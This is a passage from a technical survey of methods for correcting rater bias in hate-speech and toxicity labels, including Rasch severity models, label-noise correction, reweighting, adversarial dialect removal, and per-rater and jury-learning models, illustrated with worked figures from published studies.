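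Whether a model like Dawid and Skene's has only one solution depends partly on the number of raters. With yes-or-no labels, three raters can give eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the share of violating posts. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns, which is too few. Even with enough raters, the model fits equally well if every inferred label is reversed and every rater is assumed to be mostly wrong, so the analyst has to assume that raters usually do better than chance. Some later models also estimate how difficult each item is, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) says it is unclear whether their solutions are unique. Even a unique solution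 can be wrong if the raters' errors are not independent.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Raters can disagree without any of them being careless, because some set a higher bar for hate speech than others. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, estimated each rater's bar and adjusted for it. They had 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers answer ten questions about comments from a collection of 50,070, such as how insulting a comment was or whether it called for violence. Their model comes from a family of methods that examiners use to allow for strict and lenient markers:

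log(odds of choosing one answer over the next milder one) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*

Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how extreme the question is (genocide is more extreme than insult), *α* is the rater's severity, and *τ* is how hard it is to reach that answer. "Severity" is a confusing name, because a rater with a high value is *less* likely to call a comment hateful. Suppose the other three terms combine to 1. A rater with a severity of 0 then has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance, of choosing the more hateful answer, while a rater with a severity of 2 has a 27% chance. If both choose it, the second rater's answer is stronger evidence that the comment is hateful.

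For this to work, different workers have to rate some of the same comments. If a worker calls very few comments hateful, either the worker has a high bar or the comments were mild, and it is impossible to tell which from that worker's answers alone. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each worker 20 comments from the main collection and six from a reference set. Each of the 20 also went to about three other workers, and many workers rated the reference set.

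A model that estimates each rater's severity and each comment's hatefulness can only measure severity relative to the other raters, because adding 1 to every rater's severity and 1 to every comment's hatefulness leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. If every rater judges comments in a dialect to be more hateful than they are under the rule, the model also scores those comments as more hateful.

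The model also gives each rater a single severity, so it cannot correct a bias that depends on the target. Suppose a rater has a severity of −1 for comments about his own group and +1 for comments about another group. If he rates equal numbers of each, the model will estimate his severity at about 0 and make no adjustment. Using the same data, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* that raters were more likely to see hate in comments aimed at their own racial group, after accounting for how hateful the comments were. They call this "sensitivity" instead of bias because they doubt that such comments have one correct label.

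Giving each rater a separate severity for each target solves part of the problem. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), an earlier version of the stereotype study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, does this by fitting a separate Rasch model to the posts about each of eight groups. The results can show that one rater is stricter than others about posts on Muslims, for example, but not that raters as a whole are stricter about posts on Muslims than about posts on liberals, because each model has its own zero point.

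Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put the targets on a common scale. They fixed the hatefulness scores at the values Kennedy's model had estimated from human ratings, then estimated an adjustment for every combination of nine language models and 14 target groups. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models, for instance, labelled comments about Muslims hateful more readily than expected from the human ratings. If the human raters were too lenient about those comments, however, a perfectly fair language model would also need an adjustment.

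### Error rates that differ by group

If the developer knows how often raters make each kind of error, they can correct even a bias that all the raters share. For example, raters might wrongly mark more of one group's harmless posts as violations than another's, even though both groups break the rules equally often.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 10% | 10% |
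| Violations that raters miss | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless posts that raters wrongly mark | 20% | 5% |
| Posts labelled as violating | 27% | 13.5% |

For the first group, raters correctly mark 9 posts in every 100 and wrongly mark 18, which gives the 27%. The first group appears to break the rules twice as often as the second. If *q* is the labelled share, *m* the share of violations missed and *f* the share of harmless posts wrongly marked, the true share is:

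(*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

That gives (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70 for the first group and (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 for the second, or 10% in both cases. The result is sensitive to the error rates. If the developer believed that raters wrongly marked 15% of the first group's harmless posts, the formula would give 16% for that group, and at 25% it would give about 3%.

The error rates therefore have to come from a trusted sample, for which people carefully apply the chosen standard to relabel posts drawn at random from each group, including posts that nobody marked. The sample has to be large. With 200 harmless posts from the first group, the estimate of the 20% error rate is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the corrected share of violations could be from about 2% to 17%. With 2,000 posts, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

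Knowing the true share does not show *which* posts the raters mislabelled. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, deal with this during training. A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for disagreeing with a label and 0 for agreeing. Wang, Liu and Levy use a corrected loss whose penalties depend on the group's error rates. For the first group, they are:

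| Classifier's prediction | Penalty if labelled violating | Penalty if labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | −1/7 | 9/7 |
| Harmless | 8/7 | −2/7 |

If raters label a harmless post correctly 80% of the time and the classifier calls it harmless, the average penalty is 0.8 × (−2/7) + 0.2 × 8/7, which is 0. If the classifier calls it violating, the average is 0.8 × 9/7 + 0.2 × (−1/7), which is 1. The correct label would have given the same penalties. The raters' errors cancel out on average over many posts, even though no individual label changes. This requires errors to be random within each group. If raters wrongly mark as violating all harmless posts that contain a certain phrase, and no other harmless posts, the classifier can still learn to treat the phrase as abuse.

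Wang, Liu and Levy also warn against the common remedy of requiring a classifier to catch the same share of labelled violations in each group. In the example, a perfect classifier would fail this test. It would catch 9 of every 27 labelled violations in the first group and 9 of every 13.5 in the second, because the rest are harmless. To equalise the two shares, it would have to mark half of the first group's harmless posts as violations or stop catching half of the second group's violations.

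The warning is sound, but the paper's formula for the size of the effect is not. The formula assumes that, among items with the same given label, the classifier's decision is unrelated to the correct label. For the perfect classifier, it gives a detection rate of 30% for the first group's true violations, when the actual rate is 100%. The method's corrected fairness requirement uses the same formula, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proofs are.

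Those experiments used data on subjects such as income and credit, and the researchers added errors to the labels at random. In one, they reversed 30% of women's labels and then required equal true positive rates for men and women. Accuracy for men, whose labels they had not changed, fell from 80% to 73%. In a test with errors in both groups' labels, the corrected loss and fairness requirement reduced the largest gap in error rates between men and women from 8.4 to 1.4 percentage points, with almost no change in accuracy. But on a dataset of only 1,000 credit records, the same method widened the gap from 2.7 to 11.1 points.

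In these tests the researchers estimated the error rates from the flawed labels themselves. They trained a first classifier and treated labels it confidently disagreed with as likely errors. That can work when errors are random. But if raters consistently mark a dialect as abuse, the first classifier will learn to do the same and rarely disagree with those labels. The method can also do harm when there is nothing to correct. On the income data without added errors, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap between men and women from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Wang, Liu and Levy caution against "correcting" accurate labels.

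### Assuming that the groups are alike

A developer without a trusted sample can instead assume something about the correct labels, such as that two groups break the rules equally often. Jiang and Nachum (2019) make an assumption of this kind in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They also assume that biased raters still try to be accurate, so the raters' labels are as close as possible to the correct ones for a given amount of bias. The paper's measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to calculate how far one set of probabilities is from another.

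If the fairness standard is equal shares of violations, it follows that the correct odds for any post in a group are the labelled odds multiplied by one number for the whole group. Suppose that number is one third. A post that raters would mark 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, which become even odds, or a 50% chance. A post that they would mark 25% of the time ends up at 10%. Jiang and Nachum show that giving the training examples suitable weights has the same effect as training on the correct labels, though on a slightly different mix of posts. Their algorithm finds the weights by trial:

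1. Train a classifier on the labels as they are.
2. Compare the share of the group's posts that it marks with the share it marks overall.
3. If it marks too many of the group's posts, give less weight to those labelled violating and more to those labelled acceptable.
4. Train again, and repeat until the shares match.

One test of the idea used images of handwritten digits, with 20% of the training labels changed to "2". A classifier trained on these labels was 88.2% accurate. Adding the constraint that only 10% of the digits should be 2s raised accuracy to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved with correct labels. That 10% figure was correct and came from outside the biased labels. On a platform, nobody may know whether two groups break the rules equally often. If the method is set to expect equal rates but one group breaks the rules more often, it will treat the difference as bias and train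 the classifier to leave up some of that group's abuse.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) also assume that the groups are alike, and prove that a fairness requirement can then make a classifier more accurate. Their examples are decisions such as hiring, where biased assessors reject some good candidates from one group. The equivalent in moderation is raters who wrongly mark as violations a share *ν* of a disadvantaged group's acceptable posts, chosen at random, but never miss its actual violations. They label the other group's posts correctly. The disadvantaged group supplies a share *r* of the data. The best possible classifier has the same random error rate, *η*, for both groups and would keep the same share of each group's posts.

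The fairness requirement is that the classifier must keep the same share of posts *labelled acceptable* in each group. With unlimited data, the most accurate classifier that meets this requirement on the biased labels is also the best one on the correct labels if:

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

Suppose the disadvantaged group writes a quarter of the posts, the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and raters wrongly label 60% of the group's acceptable posts as unacceptable. Only 36% of the group's posts that the best classifier would keep are then labelled "acceptable", so a classifier trained without the fairness requirement would learn to remove everything the group writes. The left side of the condition is 0.53, so the fairness requirement prevents this. A classifier that removed all of one group's posts would also have to remove all of the other group's,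 and it would make many errors there because those posts are labelled correctly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of bias and data, provided that the best classifier is fair and also meets a robustness condition.

Blum and Stangl also consider a simpler correction, which gives the group's acceptable labels more weight until the two groups' totals match. It works if biased labelling is the only problem but can fail if the sample is skewed too. Suppose a search for abuse finds 800 posts by one group, of which 200 are acceptable. Raters mark half of those 200 as violating, and two thirds of the 600 real violations never enter the dataset. That leaves 400 posts, 100 of them labelled acceptable. The share labelled acceptable is still one quarter, so the correction changes nothing despite the mislabelling.

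The fairness requirement that works here resembles the one that Wang, Liu and Levy warn against, but the developer can trust different labels. When raters mark too much but miss nothing, every post labelled acceptable is acceptable, while the posts labelled violating include some harmless ones. A developer can therefore test fairness by comparing across groups how often the classifier marks posts labelled acceptable, but not by comparing how many labelled violations it catches. This again requires the raters' errors to be random. If raters mark all the harmless posts that contain a certain phrase, none of those posts will be labelled acceptable, and the test will not detect that the classifier removes them.

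### Two explanations for the same labels

In the example with labelled rates of 27% and 13.5%, the groups broke the rules equally often and the raters were biased. The labelled rates would be the same if the raters had wrongly marked 5% of harmless posts in both groups and 25.9% of the first group's posts had actually broken the rules. The labels should be corrected only if the first explanation is true. Collecting more labels from the same raters would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't make either explanation more likely.

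If all raters call a phrase abusive, their labels are the same whether the phrase breaks the rule or they all misunderstand it. Methods that learn from disagreement can therefore correct only the biases on which raters differ. This limit also applies to the model behind Community Notes, which estimates raters' leanings from their patterns of agreement.

Separating a shared bias from a true difference therefore requires an outside standard, such as a trusted sample, reliable knowledge of how often each group breaks the rules, or a comparison in which the correct answer must be the same. The identical insults that Enock and colleagues aimed at two parties are a comparison of this kind. It can reveal a bias, but it cannot show whether people flagged too many insults against one party or too few against the other. To correct the labels, someone still has to decide which insults break the rule.

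## Trials of methods that correct the data or the training

Researchers have tried many ways to remove a known bias from a classifier while keeping a single verdict for everyone. Some methods change the training examples or their labels, and others change how the classifier learns from them. Most trials score the corrected classifier against labels from the same raters who labelled the training data, so a real correction can look like a loss of accuracy.

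### Balancing the examples

The simplest method adds harmless examples of words that a classifier has learned to treat as toxic. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon, Li and colleagues used, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. To bring the toxic share for the most affected identity terms into line with the rest of the data, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing those terms. They assumed that the passages were harmless, and found that 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked were. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers also balanced the data separately for each range of comment lengths.

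Balancing the data raised the classifier's average AUC over ten training runs from 0.952 to 0.960 on the template sentences, and lowered it from 0.960 to 0.959 on ordinary comments. When 4,620 random article passages were added instead, the AUC on the template sentences fell to 0.946, so the gain did not come merely from having more text. Balancing does not change the raters' labels, and it would be harder to use for African American English (AAE) because there is no encyclopedia of harmless text in the dialect.

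Twitter tried the same idea on a model that kept borderline abuse out of recommendations to people who did not follow the tweet's author. As Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, the current model had scored about a quarter of the training tweets highly or users were likely to report them. This overrepresented abusive uses of many words. To find those words, the team trained a simple program to predict which tweets the model had wrongly marked, then read through the 350 words the program relied on most. They included identity terms, reclaimed slurs, words for discussing racism, and political labels such as "Republican" and "socialist".

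The team added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing these words, but left the political ones for later work. They then measured, for each word, how often the model scored a harmless tweet containing it below an abusive tweet without it. The gap in this AUC between the best and worst words narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264, while the model's overall AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.961. The AUC for some words fell, and Yee and colleagues could not find out why. Human raters labelled the extra tweets, unlike the Wikipedia passages, and marked nearly 8,000 of them as abusive. If those raters misread reclaimed slurs, the new data would reinforce the mistake.

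Reweighting achieves a similar balance without new text. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that reweighting reduced identity-term bias about as well as methods that alter the data. But it lowered overall AUC from 0.940 to 0.926 in a later trial. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT on 160,000 news-site comments and gave more weight to rare combinations of identity group and label, such as toxic comments about Muslims.

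The chance that a harmless comment about gay and lesbian people scored below a toxic comment about no particular group rose from 80% to 92%, and their average score fell from 0.17 to 0.08. Yet the share scoring above 0.9 rose from zero to 6.4%, so a platform that removed only posts above that score would have started deleting some of these harmless comments. That 6.4% was only about six comments, but the share also rose for harmless comments about Muslims (from 0.5% to 5.4%) and white people (from 0.5% to 10.4%).

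The benefits also varied by group. At a threshold of 0.5, the original classifier's error rate was 9.3 percentage points higher on comments about Muslims than on comments about no group, and 16.7 points higher on comments about Black people. Reweighting reduced the gap for comments about Muslims to 6.9 points but increased the gap for comments about Black people to 22.8 points.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

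To reduce false positives on AAE, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to stop the classifier from detecting the dialect at all. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict the toxicity label, and a second network, called the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. Training has four steps:

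1. Train the encoder and classifier in the usual way.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and train the adversary to recognise AAE from the encoder's output.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and train the encoder and classifier to predict toxicity while leaving the adversary unable to tell the dialect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds.

Step 3 minimises a loss with two parts:

*α* × toxicity loss + (1 − *α*) × dialect loss

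The toxicity loss is low when the classifier predicts the raters' label. The dialect loss is lowest when the adversary puts the chance of AAE at 50%, which is no better than a guess. Xia and colleagues set *α* to 0.05, so hiding the dialect has far more weight than predicting toxicity. With the standard logarithmic loss, the dialect loss is 1.20 when the adversary puts the chance of AAE at 90%, and 0.69 when it puts the chance at 50%. After weighting, that drop lowers the total loss by 0.49. If the probability the classifier gives to the raters' label falls from 80% to 50%, the total rises by only 0.02.

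They tested the method on the two Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues had studied. They also applied the classifiers to 20,000 tweets associated with Black users and assumed that all of these tweets were harmless. The table shows the share of harmless tweets that the classifiers marked as offensive or abusive.

| Training data | Tweets tested | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
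| Larger dataset | Its own harmless AAE tweets | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Larger dataset | Black users' tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Smaller dataset | Its own harmless AAE tweets | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Smaller dataset | Black users' tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each dataset. The method failed on the smaller dataset, where raters had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic, leaving very few harmless examples. It succeeded on the larger one, but the paper gives no false positive rates for white-aligned English, so it cannot show whether the gap between the dialects narrowed. The encoder also never fully hid the dialect, since the adversary's accuracy fell by at most ten points before the toxicity predictions collapsed.

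Making dialect harder for the adversary to predict does not always make the classifier fairer. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, applied the method to RoBERTa, a stronger language model, using the larger dataset. The accuracy of the dialect predictions fell from 83% to below 35% in most tests, but the false positive rate for the label "abusive" hardly changed, going from 8.9% to 8.7% for AAE and from 4.5% to 3.8% for white-aligned English. An encoder can prevent one adversary from predicting dialect but still keep traces of it that the classifier uses.

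The method seemed to work better after both dialects had the same mix of labels in the training data. The false positive rate for tweets in African American English then fell from 10.7% to 8.6% for "abusive", but rose from 1.5% to 4.4% for "hateful". Merging the two labels removed the improvement, so some harmless tweets may simply have moved from one wrong label to the other.

### Discarding or relabelling suspect examples

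Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used a large version of RoBERTa to compare several corrections on the same 86,000 or so tweets from the larger Twitter dataset. They left out adversarial training because Xia and colleagues had achieved only small gains with it. They also did not test the method in *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020), which reweights tweets to weaken the link between particular phrases and labels.

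One method tested, Learned-Mixin, trains two models together. The first receives only the tweet's estimated dialect, and the second receives the whole text. The first model already supplies whatever can be predicted from dialect, so there is little benefit in the second learning it too. After training, the developer discards the first model and uses the second.

The other methods filter the data and keep only a third of it. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers and removes the tweets that most of them get right, on the theory that superficial clues make those tweets easy. DataMaps follows a model through training and records the model's confidence in each tweet's given label. The study used those records to make three training sets, one each of the tweets that were easy, hard and ambiguous for the model. As a control, it also trained on a random third of the data.

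They then tried changing the labels. They assumed that a tweet in AAE and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label, and they had the language model GPT-3 translate the tweets after showing it four examples. They relabelled an AAE tweet as harmless if raters had called it toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets (12%).

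The table shows how each classifier treated AAE tweets labelled harmless, and how often it marked tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The survey tweets had no toxicity labels.

| Correction | F1 | Harmless AAE tweets marked | Black authors' tweets marked | White authors' tweets marked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.923 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.7 |
| Learned-Mixin | 0.923 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.7 |
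| Random third | 0.922 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.6 |
| AFLite | 0.919 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.6 |
| Ambiguous third | 0.925 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 1.8 |
| Hard third | 0.926 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.8 |
| Easy third | 0.919 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 1.9 |
| Relabelled | 0.916 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.5 |

The automatic corrections left most of the dialect bias in place. Training on hard tweets reduced false positives on AAE by three percentage points, but the classifier also flagged fewer tweets by white authors, and the ratio of Black to white authors' flag rates rose slightly. No filter clearly did better on that ratio than randomly discarding two thirds of the data. Filtering weakened the link between AAE and toxicity labels in the data, but this did not reliably reduce bias in the classifiers. AFLite, for example, reduced the correlation from 0.41 to 0.36 but did not change the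 false positive rate on AAE.

Reducing one bias could worsen another. A version of Learned-Mixin designed to discount swear words cut false positives on harmless tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%. But false positives on neutral mentions of groups such as Muslims rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

Relabelling produced the lowest false positive rate on AAE and the smallest racial ratio, and lowered F1 by 0.007. It had an advantage over the other methods because it used an assumption from outside the raters' labels, that translating a tweet should not change its label. But the racial ratio was still 1.5. The survey sample probably included only about 1,100 tweets by Black authors, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

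The translations were also unreliable. In one, GPT-3 replaced a reclaimed slur with "guy", which is reasonable if the slur was friendly but hides the abuse if it was not. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. If the other 16% were wrong and the sample was representative, the method mislabelled about 150 toxic tweets as harmless in the training data. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration, warn against using it in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the data.

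### Sending dialect posts to a specialist

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, used a separate classifier for tweets in AAE. Their system first runs a general classifier on every tweet. If that classifier marks a tweet as toxic, a dialect model estimates the probability that the tweet is in AAE. If the probability is at least 60%, the AAE classifier determines the final label. The researchers trained the AAE classifier first on unlabelled tweets by African American authors, to adapt it to the dialect, and then on the AAE tweets in the labelled data.

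The specialist receives only tweets that the general classifier has marked, so it can clear those tweets but can't catch abuse that the general classifier missed. Even a specialist that cleared tweets at random would reduce false positives on AAE, but it would also let more abuse through. The table compares an ordinary BERT classifier with the full system, averaged over ten training runs.

| Data and target | Harmless AAE tweets marked: BERT | Full system | Violating AAE tweets missed: BERT | Full system |
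|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Twitter dataset, toxicity | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Combined datasets, toxicity | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Combined datasets, hate speech | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% |

The system's overall accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of BERT's in all three tests. This measure does not reflect a serious loss of protection in the third test, where the system missed four fifths of the hateful AAE tweets. It missed 54.9% of hateful tweets in standard English, about the same as BERT. Speakers of a dialect often talk to one another, so the missed abuse may reach members of the group that the correction is meant to help.

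The improvement on the larger Twitter dataset is also less certain than it looks. Its test set contained only 17 AAE tweets labelled harmless, so the fall from 22.9% to 18.3% amounts to less than one tweet per run. On the combined toxicity data, the full system still marked AAE tweets 2.8 times as often as others.

Two existing methods did no better overall. One penalises a classifier for relying on listed words without considering their context, and had mixed effects on AAE. The other, Google's MinDiff, penalises differences between the two groups' scores. It was so unstable that in some runs on the larger Twitter dataset the classifier seems to have flagged almost nothing.

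### Scoring a correction on biased labels

If raters have mislabelled the test posts as well as the training posts, a classifier that overcomes their bias scores worse than one that copies it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 AAE posts, of which 400 break the rules, and raters correctly label those 400 as violations but also label 120 harmless posts as violations. A classifier that copies the raters perfectly scores 100% accuracy, while one that classifies every post correctly scores 88% and appears to miss 120 of 520 violations, or 23%.

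The measured false positive rate does not reveal the improvement either, because it covers only posts labelled harmless, and neither classifier flags any of those 480. It leaves out the 120 posts that the raters wrongly labelled harmful, which are the ones whose classification a correction for rater bias should change. A fall in this rate, such as Xia and colleagues found, shows that a classifier has become less likely to flag posts that even the raters accepted, but not whether it has stopped reproducing the raters' mistakes.

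Halevy and colleagues found signs of this problem when they read the 17 AAE tweets that their system had misclassified in one run. The system had missed ten tweets labelled toxic, but the researchers judged that five of them were not toxic, including a complaint about a diet of cottage cheese. They also thought that one of the seven apparent false positives was abusive, so they blamed the labels for six of the 17 errors. However, they were assessing their own system, and outside reviewers might have disagreed.

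The dialect model had misidentified three of the other missed toxic tweets as AAE. Two of these were attacks on Black people. The general classifier had flagged both, but the specialist, trained on few examples of such abuse, labelled them non-toxic.

The dialect model also determines which tweets the published results describe. The Xia, Zhou and Halevy teams all used the same model, released in 2016, but applied different rules for labelling a tweet as AAE. Xia and colleagues required an 80% chance of AAE and Halevy and colleagues 60%, while Zhou and colleagues chose the most likely dialect. In the larger Twitter dataset, Halevy and colleagues counted 1,265 AAE tweets, while Zhou and colleagues counted 8,260 among the toxic training tweets alone. Their false positive rates therefore cover very different sets of tweets, and it would be a mistake to rank the methods by comparing rates across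 the papers.

Zhou and colleagues compared how often a classifier marked posts by Black and white authors as toxic. This comparison avoids the biased labels but assumes that both groups write toxic posts equally often. Testing the classifier on a trusted sample of relabelled posts would be better.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' dialect comparison on recent models, but newer tests of identity-term bias show a similar pattern. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tried six corrections on BERT and three prompting methods on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. No method consistently reduced bias across race, gender and religion on all their measures.

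The researchers trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped. Afterwards, replacing a word for Black people with one for white people, or the reverse, changed the classifier's score by an average of 0.5 points out of 100, down from 3.2. But the gap in false positive rates between comments about the two groups grew from 0.5 to 5.9 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5. Telling Qwen3-4B to be fair narrowed its racial gap in false positive rates from 7.1 to 4.3 points, but made its accuracy less equal across religions. Training that penalised a classifier for relying on identity words was more successful.

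*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea as Zhou and colleagues' relabelling. It trains language models to give the AAE and standard English versions of a tweet the same score, with the model's own score for the standard English version as the target. Prompting also reduced bias in most cases, but its effect varied from run to run. The study concerns language models' judgements of tweets in general, so its results may not carry over to moderation.

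Schöpke-Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025), in *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*, argue that online communities should choose the biases that suit their members, whereas all these trials treat bias as something to remove. They examined how 2,180 US raters judged whether 101 comments were harmful, and did not test a correction. Raters' religion and political party influenced their labels most, followed by political ideology, then identities such as age, gender and race.

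That ranking suggests that the corrections tested so far don't address an important source of rater bias, since they target dialect or identity terms and Twitter's trial left out political words. A community with shared values could follow the advice by recruiting raters from its members, but a platform used by both Democrats and Republicans could not do so with a single classifier, because it would have to impose one side's standard on the other or compromise between them.

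## Trials of methods that model raters separately

When users disagree about what counts as abuse, a platform can train a model to predict how different raters would answer, instead of merging their answers before training. It can then decide whose predicted answers count. Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards such methods, which treat disagreement as information rather than noise.

Disputed posts are too important to discard. One test set in *AnnoBERT*, by Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, had 1,231 Reddit posts that experts had labelled as misogynistic or not. The experts agreed on 1,061 posts, none of them misogynistic. The other 170 included all 102 posts with a final label of "misogynistic", so discarding the disputed posts would have removed every example of misogyny.

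### Soft labels

Suppose ten people rate a post in which a gay man greets a friend with a reclaimed slur. Six of the eight raters who are not LGBTQ call the post toxic. The other two, and both LGBTQ raters, call it acceptable. A majority vote labels the post toxic, while a soft label records 0.6 toxic and 0.4 acceptable.

To learn from a soft label, a classifier needs a loss that is lowest when it reproduces the raters' split. Developers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *q* is the share of raters who said "toxic" and *p* is the classifier's predicted probability, the loss is:

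*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The table compares this with the usual loss for a majority label, which is −log *p* when the label is "toxic".

| Predicted chance that the post is toxic | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.18 |

When raters disagree about a post, training on the majority label pushes the classifier towards a confident prediction, which training on the soft label would penalise.

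However, a soft label from a few raters is imprecise. If opinion about a post is evenly divided, three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Soft labels also leave out who disagreed. The example post would have the same label if both LGBTQ raters and only four of the other eight had called it toxic. The platform must also still decide whether to keep or remove the post.

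### One output per rater

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept the raters' answers apart during training. Their model has one encoder that all the raters share and a small output layer for each rater. Training works like this:

1. The encoder turns a post into numbers.
2. Each rater's output layer uses those numbers to predict that rater's label.
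3. The loss adds up the errors for the raters who labelled the post and ignores the others.
4. The program adjusts those raters' output layers and the encoder to reduce the loss.

The model uses one encoder for all raters, so each label on a post improves the encoder even for raters who never saw that post. To classify a new post, the model predicts every rater's answer and takes a majority vote.

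The researchers tested the design on the Gab posts from the stereotype study. About three of the 18 trained raters had labelled each post. In the table, precision is the share of posts the model marked as hateful that most raters had also called hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model marked.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
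| A separate model for each rater | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Shared encoder, one output per rater | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

The shared model had the best F1 score and took only about 9% longer to train than the ordinary classifier. The two disagreed on 1,945 posts, and the shared model matched the raters' majority on 65.5% of them. Most of these were acceptable posts that the ordinary classifier marked as hateful, often because they contained slurs or the names of social groups. But the shared model also missed more hateful posts. Raising the ordinary classifier's threshold would also have reduced false positives and missed more hateful posts, so a comparison at equal recall would have been more informative.

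Variance among the separate outputs also helps identify doubtful decisions. If a share *s* of the outputs predict "hateful", their variance is *s*(1 − *s*), which ranges from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 when they are evenly split. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model's overall prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could send posts with a high variance to a human moderator.

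The Gab raters had labelled about 4,800 posts each, far more than most crowd workers do. On a dataset of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, where some of the 82 raters had labelled fewer than 100 comments, the shared model did worse than the ordinary classifier on four of six emotions. When only the 53 raters who had each labelled more than 1,000 comments were included, it did better on four of the six, although most of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

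*iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) reports less success with a modified version. It scored below an ordinary BERT classifier on all four datasets, which covered hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensive language. In the largest dataset, more than 800 crowd workers had labelled an average of 66 tweets each, which is very little to learn a person's views from. In the misogyny dataset, all three raters had labelled every tweet, so sparse labels do not explain the result, but there were only 657 tweets for training. On hate speech, both BERT models were right less than half the time on yes-or-no labels, while a simple word-based classifier was right 86% of the time. The neural training had probably gone wrong, so the hate speech result is not good evidence against the design.

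Researchers have tried to make better use of sparse labels by pooling information across raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree. AnnoBERT uses each rater's labelling history to estimate how sensitive they are to different topics, a technique borrowed from recommendation software.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, also predict each rater's answer, but they let the platform decide which raters get a vote:

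1. The operator assigns seats on a jury, such as six for women and six for men.
2. The program fills the seats at random with suitable people from among those who labelled the training data.
3. It predicts how each juror would rate the new post, and averages their ratings.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with 100 different juries and returns the median result.

The model that makes the predictions resembles film recommendation software. It combines the text of the post with what it has learned about the individual rater and the groups the rater belongs to.

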